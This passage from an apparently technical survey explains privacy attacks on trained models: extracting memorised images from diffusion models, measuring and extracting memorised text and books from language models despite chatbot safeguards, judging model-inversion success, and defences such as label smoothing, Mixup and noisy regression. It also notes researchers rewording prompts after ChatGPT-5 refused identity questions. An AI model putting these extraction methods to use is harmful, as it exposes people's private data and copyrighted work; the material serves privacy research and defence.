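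According to *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), the noise a diffusion model predicts is approximately proportional to −∇ log p, where p is the density of the noisy images. The network gives the direction in which images become more probable, but not the probability itself. Generating an image is a randomised search for a low value of −log p(x), so an attacker can use the model's ordinary sampling procedure.

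The denoising loss can also indicate memorisation, because it tends to be lower on training images. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) tested this by training 16 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, so that each image was in the training data of some models but not others. The attacker compares the target model's loss on an image with the losses of these two groups and checks which group it is closer to. This corrects for images that are easy to denoise under any model.

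An image has a different loss at each time step, and the choice of step greatly affected the attack's accuracy. Whether or not an image was in the training data, denoising it is easy when there is very little noise and hard when there is a lot. The best results came from steps 50 to 300 out of 1,000. At step 100, the attack detected 71% of training images while wrongly flagging 1% of other images. The best attacks on classifiers detected less than 20% at the same false-positive rate.

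Nasr and colleagues also used the loss to recover unknown parts of images. They hid the left half of a picture, had the model fill it in 5,000 times, and ranked the results by the target model's denoising loss divided by that of a model trained without the picture. Across 100 pictures, the ten top-ranked results were much closer to the original when it had been in the target's training data. This is the image version of attribute inference, and unlike *GAN-Leaks*, it gives the attacker information they didn't already have.

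### Extraction from Stable Diffusion

The best-known experiment by Nasr and colleagues was on Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates images from captions. They attacked it as a black box, looking for repeated images instead of using the denoising loss. Given the same caption with different random noise, a model normally produces different images. If many of them are nearly identical, the model has probably memorised a training image.

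The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in the training data and generated 500 pictures for each, or 175 million in total. They flagged a caption when at least 10 of its 500 pictures were near-copies of one another. Many pictures looked similar only because they shared a plain background, so the researchers divided each picture into 16 tiles and measured the difference between two pictures by the pair of corresponding tiles that differed most.

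Of the flagged pictures, 94 matched training images within a strict distance limit, and 109 matched when checked by eye. Most of these showed a recognisable person. The 50 highest-ranked pictures were all memorised images.

Only about one caption in 3,700 produced an extracted image by the strict measure, even though the researchers had favoured the images most likely to be memorised. They also had the captions and the list of duplicates from the public training data, which an attacker would not have for a private dataset. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-copies in the training data, though the search was designed to find such images.

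The same method recovered 23 images from 1,000 captions for Imagen, a larger model from Google. This rate is much higher than Stable Diffusion's, but the Imagen test used only the 1,000 most-duplicated images, while the Stable Diffusion test used the top 350,000. In a more informative test, the researchers targeted images unlike the rest of the training data and extracted 3 out of 500 from Imagen and none out of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion. Each of the three appeared only once in Imagen's training data, so a model can memorise an image that isn't duplicated.

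Nasr and colleagues generated about a million images from their 16 CIFAR-10 models, which don't use captions, and compared them directly with the training data. They found copies of 1,280 training images, about 2.5% of the dataset. They describe this as a check for memorisation, not an attack, because it requires the training data.

Even with access to the training data, a small distance between a generated image and a training image wasn't enough to establish a match. At a very strict distance limit, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes, which resemble many training images. The researchers therefore counted a match only if the nearest training image was unusually close compared with the next nearest ones.

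They also generated a million images from each of seven published CIFAR-10 models. The two diffusion models reproduced 232 and 301 training images, and the five GANs reproduced between 49 and 150. In another comparison, a GAN and the diffusion models had memorised 244 of the same images, when about 10 would be expected by chance. Some images are evidently easier to memorise than others, whatever the type of model.

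*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) reduced the computation needed for extraction. For some captions, a memorised image is recognisable after one denoising step, so an attacker can screen captions without generating hundreds of full images for each. Webster also extracted training images from newer systems, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. Some systems still produced largely intact copies even though their developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

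### Adding a label to a model that has none

Captions help an attacker by directing the model towards a small part of its training data. For models trained without captions or labels, *SIDE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) creates a substitute. The attacker generates images from the target model, uses a separate network to group similar ones into clusters, and treats each cluster as a class. The attacker then trains a classifier to recognise these classes in noisy images.

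Bayes' rule shows how the classifier can steer the model:

∇ log p(x | c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c | x)

The target model supplies the gradient of log p(x), and the classifier supplies the gradient of log p(c | x) for a chosen class c. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, calls this classifier guidance. Chen, Wang and colleagues multiply the classifier's gradient by a weight λ, so the attack loss becomes

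attack loss(x) = −log p(x) − λ log p(c | x)

The loss again includes a misfit term, the same cross-entropy used in attacks on classifiers. But here the attacker invents the classes, and each one stands for a kind of picture rather than a person. For large models such as Stable Diffusion, the researchers fine-tune a small set of added weights on the invented classes instead of training a classifier.

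The table gives the share of generated images that matched a training image, with ordinary sampling and with SIDE. High-similarity matches are close copies, while low-similarity matches may share only a composition or style. CelebA-HQ-FI and CelebA-25000 are smaller versions of the CelebA face dataset, and Stable Diffusion was trained on images from LAION-5B.

| Training data | Low similarity, ordinary | Low similarity, SIDE | High similarity, ordinary | High similarity, SIDE |
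|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.47% | 7.83% | 0.51% | 2.61% |
| CelebA-HQ-FI | 11.66% | 23.27% | 0.04% | 0.14% |
| CelebA-25000 | 5.00% | 20.53% | 0% | 0.03% |
| CelebA | 1.95% | 7.19% | 0% | 0.02% |
| ImageNet | 0% | 0.44% | 0% | 0.04% |
| LAION-5B | 0% | 2.22% | 0% | 0.13% |

SIDE found more matches than ordinary sampling on every dataset, and also did better than guidance from a standard classifier. But most of its matches had low similarity. The researchers generated only 2,560 images in the ImageNet test, so 0.04% is a single image. On LAION-5B, about 670 close matches among 512,000 generated images came from only about 30 different training images. In that test, the researchers looked only for images that earlier work had identified as memorised.

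The matching again required the training data. SIDE makes copies more common among the generated images, but it doesn't identify them for an attacker.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also prove that a model for one labelled subset has a lower "memorisation divergence" from that subset than a model for the whole dataset. This is weaker evidence of memorisation than it sounds, because a perfect model of dog photographs gives any dog photograph a higher probability than a perfect model of all photographs does, even if neither model trained on it. The theorem helps explain why guidance produces more matches, but it doesn't distinguish memorising individual pictures from concentrating on one kind of picture.

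An attacker can turn the comparison with a reference model into a search when someone has fine-tuned a public model on a small private collection, such as one artist's drawings. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, treat the fine-tuned model as a blend of the public model and the distribution q of the private images:

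log p_tuned(x) = (1 − λ) log p_public(x) + λ log q(x) + constant

If λ is ½, then up to a constant log q(x) = 2 log p_tuned(x) − log p_public(x), which is high for images that fine-tuning has made much more probable. The attacker can use gradients from both models to generate images that follow q. In most of the paper's tests, this method recovered about 20% of the fine-tuning images. That is a far higher share than in the attacks on Stable Diffusion, probably because the fine-tuning collections are small and the public model is an almost ideal reference.

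### Images that survive repeated noise

Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, extract training images without captions, labels or a reference model. They add noise to an image, let the model remove it, and repeat the process on the result up to 10,000 times. An ordinary image changes from cycle to cycle because the model fills in the lost detail differently each time. A strongly memorised image keeps reappearing, so how long an image lasts indicates whether the model has memorised it.

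In one run on Stable Diffusion, the process started from an unrelated photograph, settled on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles, and then moved to a room with a white sofa. Both rooms are templates that online shops use to show different artworks on the same wall, so the training data probably contains many near-copies of each. Researchers had previously identified the same two scenes by comparing the model's outputs with its training data.

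An image can be stable without being memorised. When each cycle added only a little noise, the process got stuck on blank or simply patterned images. Moderate noise led to logos and website placeholders, and stronger noise to product photographs and furnished rooms. Sharma and Martiniani confirmed the matches by reverse image search. They show a selection of the recovered images but don't give a total, so it is unclear whether the method finds more than the 94 images found in 2023.

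They also used stability to distinguish a stored picture from a general idea of one. They ran the cycles with a caption linked to a known memorised portrait, then removed the caption. In four of five runs, the portrait lasted for all 1,000 further cycles. A request for a famous album cover produced pictures that resembled the cover without copying it, and these disappeared within a few cycles after the request was removed.

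### Perplexity and compression for text

Language models do give a probability for each text, so an attacker can compute −log p(x) directly. Researchers usually report it as perplexity, which adjusts for the length of the text:

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) )

If a text has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their product is 0.001 and the perplexity is 10. The perplexity would be the same if each token had been one of ten equally likely options.

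Memorised text has low perplexity, but so do stock phrases and simple repetition. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, add that perplexity is easy to manipulate. A developer can rescale a model's probabilities to change the perplexity without changing the most likely token at any step. Small changes to the weights can also greatly affect perplexity.

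Their alternative is based on how short a prompt can make the model output a given text y. The adversarial compression ratio is

ACR(y) = (tokens in y) / (tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model output y)

The model must reproduce the training text y exactly when it picks the most probable token at each step. If a 4-token prompt produces a 20-token quotation, the ratio of text length to prompt length is 5. Schwarzschild and colleagues count a training text as memorised if this ratio is above 1.

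Estimating the ratio involves searching for a prompt of a given length that makes y more probable, then trying other lengths. The attack loss is the token-sequence loss from attacks on vision-language models, with a text prompt in place of the image. The prompt often makes no sense, but only its length matters for the ratio.

The prompt's length matters because a long prompt could contain the text and an instruction to repeat it. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^19 prompts of four tokens and 10^94 texts of 20 tokens, so hardly any of those texts can have a four-token prompt that produces them. If one does, most of the information about it must come from the model.

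Some of that information could be general knowledge of the language, which makes ordinary sentences easier to compress than random tokens. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of models with public training data. They never found a prompt shorter than the target for random token sequences, or for sentences from news articles published after the training data was collected. They found one for almost half of a set of famous quotations on the version of Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters, and for some Wikipedia sentences, though a smaller share than of the quotations. Larger models compressed more of the quotations.

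The ratio can understate or overstate memorisation. A search may miss the shortest prompt, so failing to compress a text doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised it. A chat model can also follow a short instruction to count to 1,000, which gives a very high ratio without any memorisation.

The ratio can't reveal an unknown text either, because the attacker needs all of y to compute the loss. It is more useful to a publisher who suspects that a model has memorized a particular book, or to a developer who wants to check whether a model has forgotten something. In one test, researchers trained a model on questions and answers about fictional authors and then tried to make it forget some of them. After 16 steps, the model no longer gave any of those answers word for word, but many of them could still be compressed.

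### Books from released models

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises early black-box attacks on language models, which recovered hundreds of short training sequences word for word, some of them rare or sensitive. Later studies found that an attacker can extract more from larger models and from text that appears more often in the training data. Among similar languages, models tend to memorise more from those with less training data.

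More recent work has recovered much longer texts. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* also describes analyses of models with public weights that could reconstruct certain copyrighted books almost completely. Safeguards on commercial chatbots do not reliably prevent this. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models on fourteen books and extracted long near-verbatim passages. They extracted the most text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they warn against ranking the models on this evidence because companies change these systems and the experiments covered only a limited period.

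The researchers call their figures a loose lower bound on how much of these books the models have memorised, since a model may have memorised text that the attack failed to extract. The figures are also weak evidence about other texts. Well-known books probably appear many times in the training data, in whole or in quotation, and anyone with a copy can check whether the output is right. A model is less likely to memorise a private message that appears once, and an attacker who did extract it would have no copy to compare it with.

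## Measuring success when there is no class to check

Researchers usually judge attacks on face recognisers by attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that an evaluation classifier assigns to the right person. This classifier learns from the same private photographs as the target model but usually has a different architecture. The test is unreliable even for faces, and it has no direct counterpart for a model that predicts a number.

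### How the evaluation classifier goes wrong

An image that fools the target model can also fool the evaluation classifier. In *SoK*, a 2025 survey of reconstruction attacks, Wen, Liu and colleagues show images that look like random noise but that an evaluation classifier puts in the intended class with over 90% confidence. They made these images with the 2015 pixel search, which scored 0% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so such images don't always fool the classifier.

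When the attacker uses an image generator, a failed attack still produces what looks like a face, but of the wrong person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of these faces are adversarial examples. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others trained for the same task on similar data. An evaluation classifier has the same task and training data as the target model, so these faces can fool it too.

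To test this, the researchers took reconstructions from the Plug & Play attack that, according to the multimodal model Gemini, did not show the target person. The evaluation classifier accepted 89% of them, but only 0.9% of ordinary portraits of strangers paired with random names from the private dataset. Adversarial features may not explain the whole gap, because the attack had pushed its faces towards the target and some may have resembled the target in age or hair.

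Ho and colleagues then used Gemini to re-examine 27 published combinations of attack, model and data, four of which are shown in the table. The last two columns show how often the classifier accepted reconstructions that Gemini rejected, and how often it accepted those that Gemini also accepted.

| Attack and private data | Attacker's public images | Classifier accepts | Gemini accepts | Classifier accepts, of Gemini's rejects | Classifier accepts, of Gemini's accepts |
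|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play, FaceScrub | Portraits | 91.4% | 28.4% | 90.1% | 94.6% |
| Yuan and colleagues, CelebA | Other CelebA faces | 98.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Intermediate-layer attack, FaceScrub | Faces from artworks | 72.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% | 90.9% |
| Plug & Play, dog breeds | Dogs | 82.0% | 74.6% | 61.1% | 89.1% |

In the first two rows, the classifier accepts good and bad reconstructions at almost the same rate, so its acceptance is very weak evidence of likeness. The third row suggests that even a strong attack needs a good prior. The attack that adjusts the generator's intermediate layers still fools the classifier when the generator was trained on artworks, but Gemini matches hardly any of the results to the right person. Some may look too much like paintings for Gemini to accept.

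The choice of judge also affects which defence looks best. With the evaluation classifier as judge, fine-tuning only a network's later layers on the private data seemed to protect it better than removing some of its skip connections, with attack accuracies of 34% and 43% respectively. With Gemini as judge, the accuracies were 25% and 19%, so removing skip connections seemed to protect it better.

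### How far to trust a multimodal judge

Ho and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and asked whether it showed the same person. When tested on real photographs, Gemini answered yes for 94% of those showing the same person and 4% of those showing someone else. Rewording the question changed the measured attack accuracy by about three points, while changing the reference photographs made almost no difference. ChatGPT-5 refused to answer most of the questions until the researchers removed the wording about identity.

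The researchers also compared Gemini's judgments with those of people. Four people judged each of 300 reconstructions, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the reconstructions that people accepted, but also 23% of those that people rejected. The discarded images were probably the hardest to judge, so Gemini might do worse on all 300.

In another comparison with human judgement, Gemini wrongly accepted 15% of failed reconstructions and the evaluation classifier wrongly accepted 44%, so Gemini is clearly the more reliable of the two. But the classifier's error rate is often 70% to 90% when Gemini's labels are treated as the truth, so it is more certain that the classifier accepts failed reconstructions than how often it does.

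Nguyen and colleagues' attack on vision-language models had a lower success rate when judged by the evaluation classifier than when judged by Gemini. This fits the adversarial explanation, because a vision-language model has less in common with the evaluation classifier than a face recogniser does.

Another option is to train the evaluation classifier on different data from the target model. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) do this in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*. Their target models recognise everyday objects, animals and military vehicles, for which other pictures are easy to find, but testing face recognisers would require more photographs of the same private individuals. The two classifiers would also still perform the same task, so some adversarial examples might fool both.

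### A correct prediction doesn't identify the input

For regression, the equivalent check is whether a second regression model, trained on the same private data, gives the target number for the reconstruction. A reconstruction can pass this check even if every feature is wrong. The earlier model, 2x₁ + x₂, gives 5 for both a patient at (3, −1) and a reconstruction at (2, 1). A good second model would learn nearly the same function, so it would also give about 5 for both.

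The second model could still detect inputs that exploit a quirk of one network, but it can't distinguish the patient from everyone else in the level set. Matching the output therefore shows that the optimiser works, but it doesn't show that the model has leaked anything.

### Comparing reconstructions with the truth

When there is no class to check, researchers can compare a reconstruction with the private data. This is simplest in attribute inference, where they can measure how often the attacker guesses a category correctly or how far off a guessed number is. These scores directly measure how well the attacker recovered the private fact, but they mean little unless researchers compare them with the scores of someone guessing without the model.

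*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) applies the same idea to whole records. If an attacker recovers a photograph of a car with a legible licence plate, the owner's privacy has suffered even if the background is wrong. Scores that average over a whole record can hide such differences. One example is Gower's distance, which is common for tables that mix numbers and categories:

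D(a, b) = (1/p) Σ_k d_k

Here p is the number of columns. For a numerical column, d_k is the difference between the two values divided by the column's range. For a categorical column, d_k is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't. In a table with 50 columns, getting a patient's HIV status wrong adds only 0.02 to the distance.

If the attack isn't aimed at a particular person, researchers often measure the distance from each reconstruction to the nearest training record. That distance tends to shrink as the training set grows, even if the attack gets no better, because there are more records to be close to. Generating more reconstructions and keeping the best has the same effect. Wen and colleagues therefore require the number of reconstructions to equal the number of training records. They also report coverage, the share of training records that are the nearest match for at least one reconstruction.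 An attack that produced 1,000 near-copies of one photograph would have a very small average distance but cover only 0.1% of a 1,000-image dataset.

Structural similarity can be higher for unrecognisable images than for recognisable ones. For a model trained on 20,000 celebrity photographs, Wen and colleagues reported a score of 0.346 for DeepDream, a pixel search with smoothing, and 0.162 for the attack from *The Secret Revealer*, although only the second attack produced recognisable faces. A smooth blur probably matches the general layout of a centred face better than a sharp picture of a different face does.

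Other measures give conflicting rankings of which models leak most. Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of six reconstructions, from models trained on 1,000 to 20,000 images, looked most like a given training photograph. For the attack from *The Secret Revealer*, GPT-4o most often chose the reconstruction from the model with the smallest training set, picking it for 349 of 1,000 photographs, compared with 54 for the model with the largest. By Fréchet inception distance, which compares whole sets of images, the reconstructions from the model with the largest training set scored best.

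For text, *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports exact matches and the cosine similarity between embeddings of the original and recovered texts. Near matches can be misleading, because "the scan shows a tumour" and "the scan shows no tumour" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. Similarity in meaning can also be high for reasons unrelated to the attack's success. When Wen and colleagues used Vec2Text on film reviews, the similarity was around 0.5, but the BLEU score, which counts shared sequences of words, was only about 0.01 out of 1. Some of that similarity may come from both texts being film reviews.

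### Hospital records from a diagnosis classifier

In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Reconstructing Private Data from Trained Models*, Wernqvist and Djeza (2025) faced this problem with clinical tables. They adapted Yuan and colleagues' attack by replacing its image generator with one for tables. The target model was a classifier that predicted diagnosis codes, so the thesis doesn't provide evidence about regression.

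In one setting, the model distinguished 20 diagnoses using 50 features from 82,922 hospital admissions. The attacker had records with other diagnoses from the same hospital database. Wernqvist and Djeza report three scores:

- An evaluation classifier assigned 82.1% of the reconstructions to the intended diagnosis.
- The column shape score, which compares the distribution of each column in the private and reconstructed tables, was 90.7%.
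- The pair trends score, which compares the relationships between pairs of columns, was 82.4%.

For a categorical column, the column shape score is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between each category's frequency in the private data and in the reconstructed data. If 60% of the private patients and 50% of the reconstructed ones are women, the score for the sex column is 90%.

Shuffling each column of the private table separately would preserve every column's distribution, so the column shape score would be 100%, even though the rows would combine one patient's age with another's weight and a third's medication. The pair trends score would usually fall, but a table of invented patients would also score well on it if the relationships between columns were right.

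These scores can still reveal something about a group, such as the typical weight or medication of patients with one diagnosis. Wernqvist and Djeza calculated column shape scores separately for each diagnosis and found that the attack reproduced some diagnoses well. They acknowledge that each diagnosis covers too many people for accurate inferences about any one patient.

In this experiment, lowering the attack loss also made no clear difference to attack accuracy. The loss was 13.05 with random generator inputs and 6.84 with gradient search, but accuracy only rose from 84.8% to 85.4%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

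Elsewhere in the thesis, Wernqvist and Djeza make the stronger claim that the attack breached the privacy of patients whose rows it closely matched. For each diagnosis, they list the reconstructed row that came closest to a private row by Gower's distance. In the best case, the two rows differed by 0.02 in body mass index and 0.01 inches in height, and matched in every other column.

The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Each diagnosis has over 4,000 private rows on average, so an attacker who generates equally many has about 17 million pairs to choose from, and the thesis lists only the closest. Wernqvist and Djeza also filled in some missing measurements with the column's average, so a matching height may just be the average. A generator that had learned only what such patients are generally like might produce equally close pairs.

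### Comparing with records left out of training

To test whether an attack has reconstructed training records, researchers can randomly set aside comparable records before training and use the same score to measure how close the reconstructions are to each set. If the reconstructions are just as close to the held-out records, their closeness to the training records is no evidence of record reconstruction.

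Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*, build a formal definition of security, called Narcissus resiliency, on this idea. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) illustrates it with image collections that all contain the Mona Lisa. An attacker who "reconstructs" the Mona Lisa from one collection has shown nothing, because the same picture would count as a success against any other collection. A system is Narcissus-resilient if every attacker's chance of success against the real dataset is close to the chance that the same output would count as a success against a fresh dataset. This gives each attacker their own baseline instead of a fixed one for all, as *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) points out.

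Suppose an attack on a dosing model reconstructs a patient aged 64 who is 170 cm tall and weighs 80 kg. The researchers have three records used in training and three left out of it. The ranges of the age, height and weight columns are 50 years, 50 cm and 100 kg.

| Record | Age | Height | Weight | Gower's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 65 | 170 cm | 82 kg | 0.013 |
| Training 2 | 48 | 182 cm | 95 kg | 0.237 |
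| Training 3 | 79 | 158 cm | 61 kg | 0.243 |
| Left out 1 | 64 | 169 cm | 78 kg | 0.013 |
| Left out 2 | 51 | 176 cm | 88 kg | 0.153 |
| Left out 3 | 73 | 161 cm | 70 kg | 0.153 |

The reconstruction probably just describes a common kind of patient. It matches the height of a real patient in the training data exactly and is within a year of their age and 2 kg of their weight, so the attack looks successful if we check only the training records. But the reconstruction is equally close to a patient who was never in the training data.

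One reconstruction can't show whether the attack recovers training records. If the two groups are random and equally large, and the model has learned only general patterns, the nearest record should be a training record about half the time. If it were a training record for 90 out of 100 reconstructions, that would suggest the attack recovers training records. But reconstructions from one model tend to resemble each other, so researchers should repeat the test with new random groups and newly trained models instead of treating the 100 results as independent.

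The choice of comparison records depends on the claim. To show that an attack recovered a particular photograph, researchers should keep other photographs of the same person out of training and compare the reconstructed face with both sets. If it resembles both equally well, the attack has revealed what the person looks like but hasn't copied a training photograph.

To control for what an attribute inference attack could guess without the training data, researchers can also run it on people outside that data, as Fredrikson and colleagues did for warfarin. In their tests, Jayaraman and Evans found the same risk for people inside and outside the training data, as expected if the attack is only imputing the attribute from patterns in the population.

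A planted pattern can also show whether information comes from the model. Wen and colleagues added a black square to some of the training photographs, and DeepInversion reproduced it. DeepInversion uses no outside images, so the square must have come from the target model. But many photographs contained the square, so this too is evidence that the attack recovered a shared pattern rather than a single record.

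The choice of score also affects whose exposure the control can detect. *SoK* (2026), which studies synthetic tables and is unrelated to Wen and colleagues' survey, compares two ways of detecting who was in a generator's training data: the distance from a person's record to the nearest synthetic row, and how well an attacker can reconstruct the person's hidden values. The two broadly agree on which generators leak, but for one generator, 3,269 of 10,000 training records fell above the median on one score and below it on the other. The people detected only by distance were typical people with rare hidden values whom the generator had nearly copied. Reconstruction also detected unusual people whom distance missed, more often women and members of racial minorities, whose records had no exact copy in the synthetic data.

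## Defences for regression and generative models

Most defences against model inversion were developed for face recognisers. Some alter class labels or class scores, so they cannot be used on a model without classes. Others alter the training images, the precision of the output or the amount of noise in training, and a developer could use these for regression too.

### Defences that distort class scores

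Label smoothing mixes a classifier's target vector t with an even spread over all K classes:

t_smooth = (1 − α)t + α/K

With three classes and α = 0.3, the target (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Developers use positive smoothing to make models less overconfident, but Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, found that it also helps attackers, as weight decay does in reconstruction from weights. A negative α hinders them. At α = −0.3 the target is (1.2, −0.1, −0.1), which penalises any score the model gives to a wrong class.

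An example with points in a plane illustrates the mechanism. The attack starts at a point in one class and moves it until the model is more than 95% confident that it belongs to another. With ordinary labels, the search took 763 steps and ended 3.23 units from the nearest training point. With positive smoothing, it took 3,113 steps but ended only 0.65 units away. With negative smoothing, the model was confident almost everywhere, so the search stopped after 53 steps, far from the training data.

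On the 530 people in FaceScrub, negative smoothing reduced the accuracy of the Plug & Play attack from 94.3% to 14.3%, while the recogniser's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 91.5%. On CelebA, the attack's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 26.4%, and the recogniser's fell by 3.5 percentage points.

*Confidently Wrong* (Zhang et al.) shows that much of this protection comes from the model being wrongly confident about faces it was not trained on. The average top score on strangers' faces was 0.42 for an undefended recogniser and 0.90 for one with negative smoothing. The attack starts from strangers' faces, so the target score gets close to 1 and the gradient fades before the search has reached the right person.

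The researchers tested this explanation by dividing a defended model's logits by larger and larger constants, which lowers its confidence without changing any predicted label. Attack accuracy rose from 29% to 84%, compared with 90% for an undefended model, so the defended model evidently still contained most of the information about the faces.

False certainty is also a problem for the model's users. Suppose a building sets its face recogniser's threshold so that it accepts 95% of enrolled staff. Based on Zhang and colleagues' tests, an undefended model would also accept 19% of strangers, and the model with negative smoothing would accept 98% of them.

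Neither label smoothing nor false certainty has a direct equivalent in regression. The closest equivalent of smoothing would mix each target with the average target. Under squared error, this only pulls every prediction towards the average by the same factor. Patients who shared a predicted dose would still share one, so the level sets stay the same, and the developer would have to undo the shrinkage to prescribe the right dose. False certainty relies on saturating a confidence score, which a predicted dose doesn't have.

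### Erasing and blending training images

Random erasing hides part of each training photograph. In *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) cover a square at a new random position each time the model processes the image, so it never trains on a whole face. In one test, covering 40% of each image reduced attack accuracy from 88.7% to 27.8% and raised the face recogniser's accuracy by 1.8 points. In another, covering 20% lowered attack accuracy by 29.2 points and the recogniser's accuracy by 2.8 points.

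Tran and colleagues explain the effect by comparing activations inside the network, where reconstructions from a defended model resemble the partly erased photographs more than the complete ones. Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, based on their finding that a model trained with random erasing gave strangers an average top score of 0.88. Both explanations could be right. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the defence also lowered the recogniser's accuracy by 5.8 points, so the protection without a loss of accuracy in the first result may depend on the setup.

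Random erasing doesn't use the label, so a model that estimates age from a photograph could also be trained with it. For a table, the equivalent is to replace random entries with the column average. This replacement may do little against attribute inference. In a linear regression with one feature, for example, it leaves the expected slope unchanged, because the records that keep their values still have the same relationship. All the published tests of random erasing are on image classifiers.

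Zhang and colleagues prefer Mixup, a common training technique that blends pairs of examples and their labels:

x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j, ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

Mixup trains the recogniser on blended images, so an image that is 70% one person and 30% another gets a label split in the same proportions. On FaceScrub, it cut attack accuracy from 85.9% to 10.9% and lowered the recogniser's own accuracy by 1.8 points. The recogniser's confidence on people outside its training set fell to 0.27, so overconfidence about them can't be why Mixup works. Soft labels alone don't explain the result either, because positive label smoothing, which also softens labels, left attack accuracy at 86.3%.

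Mixup works with numerical targets. An even blend of one patient on 30 mg and another on 50 mg gets a target of 40 mg. But in least-squares regression with an intercept, blending randomly chosen pairs shrinks the variances and covariances by the same factor, so the best-fitting coefficients don't change. A warfarin model of this kind would reveal as much about genotype as one trained without mixup. Mixup could still affect a nonlinear network, but Zhang and colleagues tested only face recognisers.

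### When the attacker changes the loss

All these results come from attacks with a fixed loss and fixed settings. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, kept the defended models and the image generator the same but changed the Plug & Play attack. They made the search's initial steps ten times larger and replaced the Poincaré loss with cross-entropy, either ordinary or with negative label smoothing.

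The smoothed version uses the defence's own formula to attack it. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the target logit is the score minus the target value. With α = −0.05, the target value is about 1.05, so even at a score of 1 the gradient is about −0.05 and the search keeps moving.

The table gives attack accuracy with the original attack and with the strongest of the three versions.

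| Defence | FaceScrub, original | FaceScrub, strongest | CelebA, original | CelebA, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| Mixup | 48.8% | 90.6% | 25.6% | 66.8% |
| Trap-MID, a planted decoy pattern | 40.1% | 87.3% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| Random erasing | 45.6% | 70.4% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Fine-tuning only later layers | 15.1% | 45.9% | 28.1% | 51.3% |
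| Removing skip connections | 47.4% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| AT-AT | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

The undefended models also leaked more under the stronger attacks, so a defence is most fairly measured by its gap from the undefended model in the first row. On FaceScrub, this gap fell from 72 points to 28 for negative label smoothing, from 34 to 6 for Mixup, and from 67 to 51 for fine-tuning only the later layers. Removing skip connections kept nearly all of its 35-point gap. On CelebA, the gap stayed the same or grew for most of the defences, but fell from 20 points to 3 for Mixup.

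Removing skip connections looks excellent on CelebA partly because it reduced the recogniser's accuracy from 84.5% to 53.7%. AT-AT was the only defence under which attack accuracy stayed almost the same throughout, but it isn't meant for practical use. It deliberately makes a model easy to fool with adversarial examples, to show how much privacy this can provide. Among the other models, those that were harder to fool generally leaked more, and Smith and colleagues leave open whether a practical defence can avoid this trade-off.

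Smith and colleagues measured 48.8% with Mixup even under the original attack, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' 10.9%. The two groups may have blended images to different degrees. Zhang and colleagues tested only the attacks' default loss, so it is unclear whether their version of Mixup would withstand the stronger attack.

If a defence keeps attack accuracy low under one loss, that is weak evidence that it will do so under another, and weaker still that it will stop an attack on a different kind of model. For example, the warfarin attack tries each possible genotype in turn and uses no gradient, so a defence that works by misleading a gradient search wouldn't hinder it.

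### Less precise outputs

A company can defend its model by rounding the outputs or adding noise to them. For classifiers, an attacker can get around this by using only the predicted label. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private* (2022) describes an attribute inference attack that does this, so rounding the confidence scores or adding noise to them doesn't stop it.

A regression model doesn't return a class label with its prediction, so rounding the prediction removes information that the attacker can't get elsewhere in the same answer. How much this matters depends on the attack. In the model 2x₁ + x₂, an attacker who knows x₂ and sees the output rounded to a whole number can still place x₁ within 0.25 of its true value. In the invented warfarin example, the three genotypes gave predictions of 30, 40 and 50 mg, and the model's typical error was 10 mg. Rounding predictions to the nearest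 5 mg would shift each by at most 2.5 mg and barely affect the attacker's guess. Rounding coarse enough to hide the genotype would also hide differences in dose that doctors need.

### Adding noise where the sensitive feature enters

Differential privacy has had a direct test on regression, in the warfarin study. The noisy regression there used a method from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Functional Mechanism*. For linear regression, the training loss expands to

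Σ_i y_i² − 2 Σ_j (Σ_i y_i x_ij) w_j + Σ_j Σ_l (Σ_i x_ij x_il) w_j w_l

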